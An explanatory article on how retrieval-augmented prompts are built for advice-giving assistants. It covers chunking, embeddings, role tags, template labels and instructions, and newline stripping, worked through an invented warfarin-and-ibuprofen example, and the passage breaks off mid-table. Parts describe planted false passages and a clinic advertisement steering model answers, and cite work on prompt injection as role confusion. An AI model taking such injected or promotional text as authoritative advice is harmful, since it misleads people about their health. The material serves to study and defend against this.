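# Prompt construction for advice-giving: how retrieved text joined to a user's situation steers a language model

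## What does the model receive when an assistant looks something up before giving advice?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting how a given text continues. On its own, it can draw only on its training, which may be out of date or may not cover a particular clinic, employer or law. Many assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents to answer from. A program searches a document store or the web for relevant passages, adds them to what the person wrote, and sends everything to the model together. People ask these assistants for facts and also for advice about medicines, money and work, where the right answer depends on who is asking.

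The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer. The user usually typed only a small part of it. The rest consists of the developer's instructions and the retrieved passages, whose writers may not know that the assistant exists.

### One stream of tokens

Before the model processes a prompt, a small program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, and marks such as a comma or a line break. "Knee" may be one token and "warfarin" several, depending on the model. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that means "stop". The answer is therefore a continuation of the prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, likewise explains that models continue a sequence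 of tokens whether or not they have chat training.

So the evidence and the question have no separate channels into the model. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this down formally. Take K retrieved passages and join them end to end into one context, $c = d_1 \cdot d_2 \cdots d_K$, where the dot means "followed by". Then add the question q. The answer comes from

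$$p(\,\cdot \mid c \cdot q)$$

which is the probability of each possible continuation, given context and question as a single string. Any token in that string can shift the probabilities, and that includes the colons and the blank lines.

### From document to passage

Before anyone asks a question, the builder collects documents and converts them to plain text. The program in *The Effect of Text Chunk Size on Retrieval-Augmented Generation Performance* (2026), for example, removes page numbers, surplus line breaks and the hyphens that split words across lines. Some programs replace every line break with a space, which is called newline stripping. The program then splits each document into passages, because a long document is harder to search and may not fit into the model's input. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens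 as the typical size. A tutorial from LangChain, which makes tools for building such systems, splits a 43,133-character blog post into 64 passages of up to 1,000 characters, with an overlap of 200 characters so that less context is lost at the cuts.

Where a splitter cuts a page matters a good deal for advice. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* page gives the dose near the top and lists people who may not be able to take the drug much further down, after the side effects. Splitting the page can easily produce a passage that includes the dose but leaves out that list.

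The program then gives every passage an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same software embeds it, and the program compares it with each stored passage. Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score the match with the inner product, $\mathrm{Sim}(q, e_i) = q^\top e_i$, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the ibuprofen question is (0.6, 0.8), a dosing leaflet is (0.8, 0.6) and a page about hospital parking is (0.8, −0.6), the leaflet scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the parking page scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The program keeps the few passages with the highest scores, two in LangChain's tutorial and five in the main experiments of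 *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

That score measures closeness of meaning. It doesn't account for whether a passage is true, who wrote it, or whether it fits the person, so an advertisement about ibuprofen for sore knees can score as high as or higher than a medical warning.

Many systems also rework the question before they search. Li and colleagues have a small model add related keywords. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) turns the question into one or more search queries and re-ranks the results. Rewriting the question can remove the person's circumstances. If the rewritten query is "ibuprofen knee pain", it lacks the word "warfarin", which would have helped move the warning list towards the top. LangChain's simplest design has a related weakness because it searches with only the person's latest message. If they mentioned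 warfarin two messages earlier, that fact would still be in the conversation, but the search would not include it.

Finally, the assistant joins the passages and pastes them, along with the person's message, into a template, which is fixed text with empty slots. The model then continues the text.

### The warfarin example in full

A person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for knee pain. The search returns three passages: (A) a general dosing leaflet, (B) a warning list and (C) a clinic's promotional page. All three are inventions for the sake of illustration, although A follows the NHS page closely and B resembles real warning lists. The developer's template has two slots, in curly brackets:

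```
Answer the person's question using the passages below. If the passages do not help, tell the person that you do not know.

Passages:
{passages}

Person's message:
{situation}

Advice:
```

The program fills the first slot with the three passages, a blank line between each, and the second with the user's situation, here a two-sentence message. This is the finished prompt:

```
Answer the person's question using the passages below. If the passages do not help, tell the person that you do not know.

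Passages:
Most adults can take ibuprofen for joint pain. The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets, up to three times a day, with food. Leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than six tablets in 24 hours.

Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen if you:
- have had a stomach ulcer
- have heart, liver or kidney disease
- are pregnant
- take a blood thinner such as warfarin

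Knee pain holding you back? Ibuprofen is a safe first step for sore knees. Start today, then book a free assessment at our clinic.

Person's message:
I take warfarin and my knee has hurt for a week. Is it safe to take ibuprofen?

Advice:
```

The text stops after "Advice:" because that is where the model takes over. At least three kinds of author had a hand in it:

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Words |
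|---|---|---|
| The two-sentence instruction and the lines "Passages:", "Person's message:" and "Advice:" | Developer | 26 |
| Passage A, the dosing leaflet | Stranger | 43 |
| Passage B, the warning list | Stranger | 30 |
| Passage C, the clinic's page | Stranger, with something to sell | 24 |
| "I take warfarin … take ibuprofen?" | User | 17 |

Strangers wrote 97 of the 140 words. The developer's program added the blank lines between passages, and whoever wrote the warning list added its line breaks and hyphens, but nothing in the finished text marks the difference. The clinic's page has no heading or web address, so the only hint of its origin is the phrase "our clinic".

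### Role tags, and whose turn the passages sit in

Current chat models also use role tags, special markers that show whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. The developer's program keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, and a chat template turns the list into one row of tokens with markers at the boundaries. Hugging Face shows two models built from the same base model that mark the user's turn differently, and warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the exact markers for each model it tests for the same reason. The last marker usually opens the model's own turn. If a program leaves it out, according to Hugging Face, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, as one would expect from a machine that continues text.

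The tags also carry rank. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the intended order: the developer's system text outranks the user's messages, and text from a tool, such as a fetched web page, should inform the answer without giving orders. (Models also judge who is speaking by how a text sounds, which is one reason the tags separate sources badly in practice.)

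Retrieved passages, however, often don't get a tag of their own. LangChain's tutorial shows them placed in a tool result, in the developer's system text, or at the end of the user's own message. The default template in *Chat Prompts Customization*, from the documentation of LlamaIndex, another popular toolkit, puts general rules in the system text and sends the passages and the question together as one user message. Liu and colleagues do the same in their experiments with chat models. In the warfarin prompt, this arrangement would leave the two-sentence instruction in the system text and move everything else into the user's turn, which would then hold 118 words, 17 of them written by the user. The tags would not distinguish the clinic's advertisement from the person's own account of their medicines.

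### Why a true passage can still make bad advice

Researchers mostly test RAG on factual questions. Liu and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer, and they call this a simplification. On one of their two question sets, they count a response as correct if it contains the expected word or phrase. That works for "Which pier is a Grade II* listed building?" but not for "Is ibuprofen safe for knee pain?", because the answer depends on the person.

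Most adults can take ibuprofen within the recommended dose, but this person takes warfarin and should not unless a professional agrees. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* page says people on warfarin should tell their doctor before they start any type of ibuprofen. *Ibuprofen for adults*, from New Zealand's Healthify, is stricter and lists warfarin among the reasons not to use the drug at all. Patient.info's *Can I take 200 and Warfarin together?* explains that both drugs thin the blood in different ways, so their effects add up, and that ibuprofen can also irritate the lining of the stomach and intestines, which may then bleed. It advises avoiding ibuprofen unless a doctor specifically says otherwise. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, though people on warfarin should still check with a pharmacist first.

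Every sentence in passage A is accurate for the readers it was written for. The mistake would be to apply what it says about "most adults" to this user. To avoid that, the model has to connect "I take warfarin" in the message with the last line of a list earlier in the prompt. It also has to give that line more weight than a dosing schedule that looks like a direct answer and an advertisement that repeats the question's words ("safe", "ibuprofen", "knee"). Factual questions rarely require this, because the passage containing the answer is usually enough, whoever asks.

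Advice can also depend on information missing from the prompt. If the person hadn't mentioned warfarin, the best reply might have been to ask about other medicines. The template above doesn't suggest asking, because it gives the model two options, answering from the passages or saying it doesn't know.

### What the builder decides

A developer makes each of the following choices about the prompt's wording and layout, sometimes by accepting a toolkit's default without looking at it.

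- The instructions. LlamaIndex's default tells the model to answer from the context "and not prior knowledge". That could do harm in the warfarin case if the search missed passage B, since a model may well have learned about the interaction in training. LlamaIndex also shows how much can hang on this text. With only an essay by the investor Paul Graham in the store, the question "Who is Joe Biden?" got the reply that the information provided held no details about him. Under a template that told the model always to answer, even if the context was no help, the same question got a short biography. This is one question in a demonstration, so it illustrates the switch and doesn't measure it.
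- The labels, such as "Passages:" in the example or "Reference:" and "Context:" elsewhere. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, note that many systems treat them as cosmetic.
- The separators. A blank line is the plainest choice. LlamaIndex's default puts a row of hyphens above and below the context, and LangChain recommends an opening and a closing tag around it.
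- The order, and where the person's message stands. A program can paste passages by similarity score or, as in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, in the order in which they stood in the document.
- The number of passages. With two instead of three, one of A, B and C would be missing, and the similarity score would decide which.
- The sources. Someone chose to let the clinic's page into the store, or to search the open web, where such pages are common. The builder also decides whether the model learns where a passage came from: *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends sending the source, address and date along with the text.

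The prompt also affects what the person learns about the sources. Aalto University's *Knowledge, Retrieval, and Evaluation*, a course text, suggests asking the model to cite the passages it used, so that people can check the answer. LlamaIndex's default prompt tells the model not to refer to the context at all. Under that rule, a person who read that ibuprofen is a safe first step for sore knees couldn't tell that the sentence came from an advertisement.

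## How much do the template's instructions and labels change the answer?

### The same false statement under different labels

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a label such as "Reference:" changes the answer. They took 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with up to ten answer options per question, and picked one wrong option for each at random. They then added a false sentence to the prompt, in the form "The answer is (B)" followed by the wrong option's text. They varied only the label in front of this sentence, and every prompt ended by asking for the letter only.

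Their measure is the adoption rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the planted wrong answer. For a label $\ell$ it is

$$\mathrm{AR}(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{i,\ell} = w_i\right]$$

where n is the number of questions, $w_i$ is the wrong option planted in question i, and $\hat{y}_{i,\ell}$ is the model's answer to that question under the label. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A model that ignores the sentence and makes some other mistake adds nothing to the rate.

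OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no false statement. When a false statement was added, the model gave the planted answer on 95.6% of 500 questions with the label "Instruction:", 80.2% with "Reference:", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% with "Example:". On 345 questions, it gave the planted answer under "Reference:" but not under "Example:", and the reverse happened once.

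A model can read "Instruction: The answer is (B)" as an order to write B, so the 95.6% may reflect following an instruction as much as accepting a claim. The label "Reference:" is closer to what a retrieval system does. The statement still has an effect when it is labeled "Example:". GPT-5.5 got 14.6% of the questions wrong without any prompting, and if those errors fell evenly across the nine wrong options, it would have chosen the planted one less than 2% of the time.

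Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are adoption rates.

| Model | Correct with no false statement | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 95.6 | 72.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 74.8 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
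| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4 | 85.4 | 73.4 | 32.0 |

"Example:" produced the lowest adoption on all four models, but the ranking of the other labels varied. On Llama-3-8B, the highest rate (88.4%) came from "Zorple:", a word Zhu and colleagues made up, while "Note:" reached 88.0%. This fits poorly with the idea that labels work by lending a statement authority, at least on this model. Zhu and colleagues claim only a coarse pattern, in which "Example:" suppresses adoption and labels that suggest a source or an order don't.

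With Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probabilities just before the model answered. Under "Instruction:", the wrong option's log-probability averaged 9.2 higher than the correct option's, or odds of roughly 10,000 to 1. Under "Example:", the correct option led by 5.7, or about 300 to 1.

### How far the label effect reaches

Wording elsewhere in the prompt can also raise adoption. When the closing line was changed to "Based on the reference above, choose the correct answer", GPT-5.5's adoption rate reached 99.6% under "Reference:". Under "Example:" it rose from 11.6% to 26.8%, so that label still limited adoption, but less than before. Closing lines like this are common in RAG templates.

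Labels can also be nested, as when a developer's template includes a web page with its own headings. Zhu and colleagues found 82.6% adoption in this test with "Reference:" alone, but 28.2% when they put it inside "Example:" and 26.2% when they put "Example:" inside "Reference:". If models simply reacted to the word "Reference", they would have adopted the statement far more often in both nested versions.

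On arithmetic, the planted answer had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 never adopted it when it was presented as a "previous solution" to a school word problem, and another DeepSeek model adopted a more direct hint 7.5% of the time. The model probably works out the sum itself, so it doesn't need to copy an answer. Advice probably falls somewhere in between. A model can't calculate that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, but it may remember that they do and can then reason about the person's situation.

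Two further tests on GPT-5.5 come closer to advice. One presented the false claim as a reported passage ("A background passage states that…"). GPT-5.5 adopted the claim 39.4% of the time under "Reference:", 29.8% with no label and 23.2% under "Example:". The gap between "Reference:" and "Example:" shrank from 69 percentage points to 16. The smaller gap is the better guide to what a label might do around a real leaflet, although leaflets, unlike these passages, don't state which exam option is correct.

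In the other test, the model had to answer in a short phrase instead of a letter. The adoption rate was still 76.0% with "Reference:" and 5.2% with "Example:", but with no label it dropped from 72.4% to 15.2%. Much of the adoption without a label in the main test therefore seems to have depended on the multiple-choice format.

These results come from one preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, and most of its tests are multiple choice. Each prompt contained one blunt false claim, whereas a RAG prompt usually contains several passages that may disagree. The study also didn't test requests for advice. The results show that a label can change the answer substantially, but a developer couldn't use them to estimate the size of the effect in a health assistant. Zhu and colleagues don't present labels alone as a defence.

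### "Only from the context" or "if it helps"

The template's instruction usually sets a rule for cases where the passages and the model's own knowledge disagree. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) says a model should trust its own knowledge if the passages contain errors, trust the passages if its knowledge is out of date, and refuse to answer if both have failed. The developer has to write one instruction for all three cases, without knowing which will apply to the next question.

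Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*RAG-Stress*, 2026) compared a strict rule with a permissive one on fifteen systems. The strict rule made the documents the "primary source of truth" and asked for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive rule let the model use documents when helpful but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". For each system, they found the questions it answered correctly without documents. They then edited one statement in a document to support a wrong answer, and counted how often the system switched to that answer.

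On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer in 21.4% of cases under the strict rule, which orders the model to follow the documents, and in 9.8% under the permissive rule, which lets the model overrule them. The rates were 18.7% and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 41.7% and 24.3% for Llama-3-8B. All fifteen systems switched more often under the strict rule, in both English and Chinese, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising. Rewording both rules on two of the models left a gap of about 8 to 12 points. The results under the permissive rule may be more worrying, because GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models, still gave up a correct medical answer almost one time in ten.

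Zhou and colleagues separately tested whether a strict rule helps when the model is wrong and the document is right, using trivia questions that two small models had got wrong without help. Llama-3-8B corrected itself on 72.4% of the questions under the permissive rule and 70.4% under the strict one, and Qwen3-8B did so on 72.9% and 73.0%. The strict rule gave no measurable benefit, though two small models and a trivia set are limited evidence. It should help more where a fact has changed since the model's training and the old version is still widely known, such as a revised dose limit, because a permissive rule may lead the model to prefer the old figure.

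The strict rule also causes errors when the search returns the wrong material. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt that told it to answer only from the passages or reply "Not enough information". With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages, it got 0 of 147 right because it declined every time. With ordinary retrieval it got 77.6% right, still fewer than with no passages. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and replied "Not enough information" with them. The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the model always declined when the passages were irrelevant.

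Whether that refusal is a failure depends on the question. "I don't know" is the best available answer when someone asks about a clinic's opening hours and the search finds nothing. If someone about to take a tablet asks whether it is safe, "I don't know" is still better than a false "yes", but it leaves out a warning the model could have given.

A middle course is to tell the model to use the passages but check them against established facts. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2,250 questions whose passages they had deliberately altered. Accuracy rose from 63.0% with an ordinary RAG prompt to 73.5% with that instruction. Nearly all of the gain came from passages with a swapped name or a direct contradiction. The instruction changed accuracy by about one point or less where they had shifted a date or added distracting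 material.

They also tested a longer, five-step prompt, in which the model states the passages' answer and its own, compares them, isolates the claim in dispute and then decides. Accuracy with this prompt was 78.1% on altered passages, but on unaltered ones it fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. The five-step prompt is therefore more accurate overall than the ordinary one only if more than about 54% of questions arrive with altered passages, a rate few document stores would reach.

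### Small changes of wording, and long lists of rules

How an instruction is worded seems to matter less than what it tells the model to do. Li and colleagues wrote three helpful prompts and two deliberately misleading ones for a RAG system built on Mistral 7B, a small open model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the helpful prompts scored between 23.2 and 23.9 on one measure of how closely the words matched a reference answer, while the misleading ones scored 7.5 and 8.6. Li and colleagues conclude that even slight changes in wording can influence performance, but their evidence for this is weak, since the three helpful prompts scored within a point of each other on every measure but one. The misleading prompts' scores do show that an instruction working against the task makes answers much worse.

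The number of instructions also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as including certain words or writing a set number of paragraphs. Depending on the model, 59% to 94% of essays met every rule when there were ten, 9% to 31% when there were forty, and almost none when there were eighty. The test is strict, since breaking one rule out of eighty counts as failure. Still, advice templates tend to collect rules about tone, disclaimers and when to mention a doctor, and the rule a model misses could be the one about checking other medicines.

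### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

A developer can also write the same template in different formats. Markdown marks headings and lists with symbols such as # and -, while YAML and JSON are formats for structured data. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on identical content in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON.

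The differences between formats were sometimes very large. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam set, one GPT-3.5 version scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, while a GPT-4 version scored 73.9% with JSON and 81.2% with Markdown. Another GPT-4 version solved 76.2% of a set of programming tasks when the prompt was in plain text and 22.0% when it was in JSON. He et al. concluded that no format was best for every model, and that GPT-4 was generally steadier than GPT-3.5. These models are now several generations old, and the tests didn't involve RAG.

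Newer results show smaller effects from formatting in short prompts. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports slight gains on programming tasks from reformatting the prompt, with JSON doing best overall. Eliav presented the same invented facts as Markdown, plain lines, prose and a table, and asked five models to find particular ones. In prompts of up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every format.

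Large gaps appeared only in much longer prompts. At a nominal 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain lines and between 82% and 87% in the other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines, at 87% against 67% for Markdown. Eliav's paper has one author and no peer review, and finding a fact is easier than giving advice. But the warfarin prompt is only 140 words long, and at that length the choice between Markdown and plain text is unlikely to be what decides a current model's answer. (Separators and spacing, which change along with the format, can have effects of their own.)

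### Two templates for the warfarin question

Suppose a developer is choosing between two templates. Template 1 combines a strict rule with the label "Reference:".

```
Answer only from the references below. If they do not contain the answer, tell the person that you do not know.

Reference:
{passages}

Person's message:
{situation}

Advice:
```

Template 2 combines a permissive rule with the label "Example:".

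```
Use the texts below if they help. If they conflict with well-known medical facts, go by the facts.

Example:
{passages}

Person's message:
{situation}

Advice:
```

What follows is reasoning from the studies above, and nobody has run these two prompts as a test.

If the search returns all three passages, Template 1 pushes the model towards the clinic's promotional page (C) as much as towards the warning list (B). The model still has to link the person's warfarin to the warning list by itself.

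Template 2 pushes the model to rely on its own knowledge. The "Example:" label probably weakens C's influence on the answer, but it weakens B's too. This matters little for warfarin if the model already knows the interaction. But if a drug came onto the market after the model was trained, B might be the only source of the warning, and Template 2 would be the worse choice.

If the search misses B, Template 2 has a clear advantage. Under Template 1 the model has only the dosing leaflet (A) and the advertisement to go on. It may reply that it doesn't know, or it may reply that ibuprofen is fine, since both passages contain an answer of sorts. Template 2 leaves it free to mention the bleeding risk.

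The rules in both templates cover only disagreements between the passages and the model's own knowledge. The leaflet is accurate, so even the permissive rule gives the model no reason to set it aside for this person. A developer would have to add a line asking the model to check each passage against the medicines and conditions the person mentions. None of the experiments above tested such a line.

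## What changes when line breaks are stripped or spacing is altered?

A retrieval system uses each passage in the search and again in the prompt, and a builder can replace line breaks with spaces for either use or both. Replacing them before embedding may change which passages the search returns, while replacing them before pasting a passage into the prompt changes the text the language model reads.

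### Stripping before the search

Sample code has helped the habit of stripping line breaks persist. OpenAI's guide *Vector embeddings* has an example that prepares 1,000 food reviews for search. A function replaces every line break in a review with a space before requesting the embedding, and OpenAI gives no reason for this. The function changes only its own copy of the text, so a program could still paste the original review, with its line breaks, into a prompt.

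That separation disappears if a developer strips line breaks earlier, while cleaning the documents, because every later step then gets the flat text. The splitter commonly cuts at blank lines, and without them it is more likely to cut through the middle of a list.

LangChain's toolkit has a setting that strips newlines, which LangChain says OpenAI recommends for older models but may not suit every use. OpenAI's guide no longer recommends stripping, nor does it advise against it. Its basic example sends the text unchanged, while its food-review example strips line breaks even though it uses the newer text-embedding-3-small. That example also stores its results in a column called "ada_embedding", presumably named after the earlier model text-embedding-ada-002, so the stripping line may well be a leftover too. A toolkit may still strip line breaks in a new system unless the builder turns the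 setting off.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Do embedding models treat line breaks, list/bullet formatting etc as semantically meaningful?*, one participant embedded a text with Markdown symbols and a version with most of them removed. The two embeddings had a similarity of 0.975, where 1 means identical, and scored 0.322 and 0.329 against the same search query. This suggests that a change of layout moves the score only slightly, but the test used a single text and both versions kept their line breaks, so the effect of stripping them is still uncertain.

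Even a small change in score can decide which passages reach the prompt. Suppose the program keeps the three highest-scoring passages, the warfarin warning list (B) is third with 0.329, and a page about knee braces is fourth with 0.325. If stripping lowers B's score by 0.007, the knee-brace page replaces it and the prompt contains no warning. If the gap between the two scores were larger than 0.007, B would stay in the prompt.

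It also makes sense to remove some line breaks, because text taken from a PDF often has meaningless breaks in the middle of sentences, wherever the printed line ended. The forum thread began with such a text, which also contained a short list whose breaks did matter. Replacing every break with a space repairs the sentences but runs the list items together. The person who asked the question showed a more careful version that joined the broken lines and kept the list items on their own lines, but it still ran a heading into the sentence below it.

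### How a line break reaches the model

The model receives each token as a number, including tokens for spaces and line breaks. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. The letter "D" is token 35, and "D" with a space in front of it is token 423. The model has to learn from its training text that the two mean nearly the same thing. Before a digit, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) keeps the space as a separate token.

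Many current tokenizers have one token for a single line break and another for a blank line, and some merge a full stop with the break that follows it. The details differ between models, and a developer can check them by running text through the model's tokenizer.

When a space replaces a line break, it usually doesn't get its own token, because it attaches to the next word. A line break between "Warfarin" and "Knee" puts a separate token between the two words, while "Warfarin Knee" typically has none, only a slightly different token for "Knee". The model then has to work out from the words alone that one text has ended and another has begun.

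### The warfarin prompt without its line breaks

Suppose the program strips each passage before pasting it but leaves the template alone. The blank lines between passages survive, and only B changes much:

```
Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen if you: - have had a stomach ulcer - have heart, liver or kidney disease - are pregnant - take a blood thinner such as warfarin
```

This is ugly but clear, since the hyphens still mark the items. The result is worse if the program strips the finished prompt:

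```
Answer the person's question using the passages below. If the passages do not help, tell the person that you do not know. Passages: Most adults can take ibuprofen for joint pain. The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets, up to three times a day, with food. Leave at least four hours between doses and take no more than six tablets in 24 hours. Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen if you: - have had a stomach ulcer - have heart, liver or kidney disease - are pregnant - take a blood thinner such as warfarin Knee pain holding you back? Ibuprofen is a safe first step for sore knees. Start today, then book a free assessment at our clinic. Person's message: I take warfarin and my knee has hurt for a week. Is it safe to take ibuprofen? Advice:
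```

Without line breaks, the warning after the dosing leaflet looks like part of the leaflet, though it is still a separate sentence because the leaflet ends with a full stop. The warning list, like many lists, has no full stop at the end, so its last item, the one that matters most to this person, runs straight into the advertisement: "such as warfarin Knee pain holding you back?"

Some cleaning programs remove bullets and hyphens as well. If the program also happened to paste the warning list before the dosing leaflet, the model would read this:

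```
Ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen if you: have had a stomach ulcer have heart, liver or kidney disease are pregnant take a blood thinner such as warfarin Most adults can take ibuprofen for joint pain.
```

"Take a blood thinner such as warfarin" was a condition in a list, but here it can be read as an instruction. The permission for "most adults" immediately follows it. A person reading slowly can still work out the meaning without help from the layout, and a strong model probably can too.

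The border between the passages and the person's own words depends on the label "Person's message:", which survives stripping. A template that relied on a blank line there would produce "book a free assessment at our clinic. I take warfarin and my knee has hurt for a week." Nothing then marks the point where the clinic stops and the user starts. (A blank line is weak protection anyway, since anyone who writes a web page can put blank lines and labels in it.)

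### Large effects from single characters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this kind of change systematically. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied the layout of each prompt while keeping its words. The variations included the mark after a field name such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, and capital letters. For each task they sampled ten layouts and calculated the spread

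$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

where $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy with layout $p_i$. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several open models of the time, and the largest was 76 points, on a version of Llama 2. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points.

Adding or removing a space after the labels in a prompt can change a model's accuracy substantially. On one task, adding a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. On another, removing the space after "input::" and "output::" raised it from 41.8% to 61.6%. No rule such as "always leave a space" worked for both tasks, and layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another.

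These are selected extremes, and the spread overstates what a developer should expect from one edit, because it compares the best layout with the worst and grows as more layouts are tried. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes at random, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under one way of scoring and 11% under another. They also found that on Llama-2-7B, the mark after a field name had a clear effect by itself on 22% of 31 tasks, while the spacing between fields, which is what newline stripping changes, did so on 1%.

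A later study found wide ranges on newer models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, looked at prompts that contain worked examples, meaning sample questions with their answers filled in. They varied only the character between one example and the next, trying 30 of them, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. These are the accuracies on the exam set MMLU, in percent:

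| Model | Best character | Worst character | Average of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 |

GPT-4o has the widest range, but its average is much closer to its best score than to its worst, so the question mark was an outlier. Developers are unlikely to separate texts with a question mark. The line break was among the best choices overall, which is a modest reason to keep it.

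Su and colleagues also compared line breaks with spaces as separators between examples. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into categories, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on the separator. To find out why, they used a lookup task, in which the model has to find one key among several in the prompt and return its value. They estimated each key's influence on the output by blanking out pieces of the input. The right key scored 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces. This fits the idea that a border helps the model find the relevant text, at least for a small model on an artificial task.

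These numbers may overstate the effect. Llama-3.1-8B never got above 52.0% on MMLU in this study, but it scored at least 67.3% in *Mind the Gap* without any worked examples. Su and colleagues say they chose a plain set-up to allow consistent comparison, not to get the best scores. One more odd character may more easily throw off a model that is already struggling with a prompt's layout.

### A space in place of a line break

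The closest match to newline stripping is a test in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where models rate the sentiment of reviews and tweets or identify hateful and offensive posts. The standard prompt for a five-step scale contains 25 worked examples, each with a "Sentence:" field on one line and a "Label:" field on the next. One variation puts both fields on the same line, separated by a space, and keeps the break between examples.

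Stripping the line breaks lowered accuracy on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by an average of 7.9 points over five datasets. Adding a tab after the line break lowered it by 3.2 points, and replacing the colon after each field name with a space lowered it by 5.5. With the space, the share of answers that changed when the examples were reordered also rose by up to 15.6 points.

This fits poorly with Sclar and colleagues' finding that the spacing between fields rarely had a clear effect by itself, but the models, tasks and statistics all differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The newer study also gives a reason for caution, because Qwen3-8B was 7.1 points more accurate with no worked examples than with the full set. As in the study by Su and colleagues, the spacing hurt performance in a prompt whose examples already seemed to be doing so. Retrieved passages differ from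 worked examples in that the model doesn't have to infer a pattern from them.

Wang and colleagues tested ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only for sensitivity to order and position. They varied spacing only on Qwen3-8B.

### Where spacing mattered less

*Mind the Gap* covers a narrower question, whether to put a space after "Answer:" at the end of a multiple-choice prompt. Tests often score these prompts by comparing the probabilities of the tokens for A, B, C and D. With the space, the model continues with a letter such as "D", and without it, the model continues with a space and the letter as one token. Leaving the space out was better for all fifteen open models on MMLU, but only by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The largest gain, over 11 points, came from one model on a different test.

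When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before choosing a letter, the gain shrank further, to half a point, and was no longer statistically significant. An advice assistant writes whole sentences, often after some reasoning, so the effect probably matters little for its answers. It does support the small precaution of leaving no trailing space after a label that ends a template, such as "Advice:" in the warfarin template.

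In *PromptPrism* (2025), Jeoung, Chen and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the separators between the main parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, the examples and the question. They had the model write a short text and scored it from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

| Separator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
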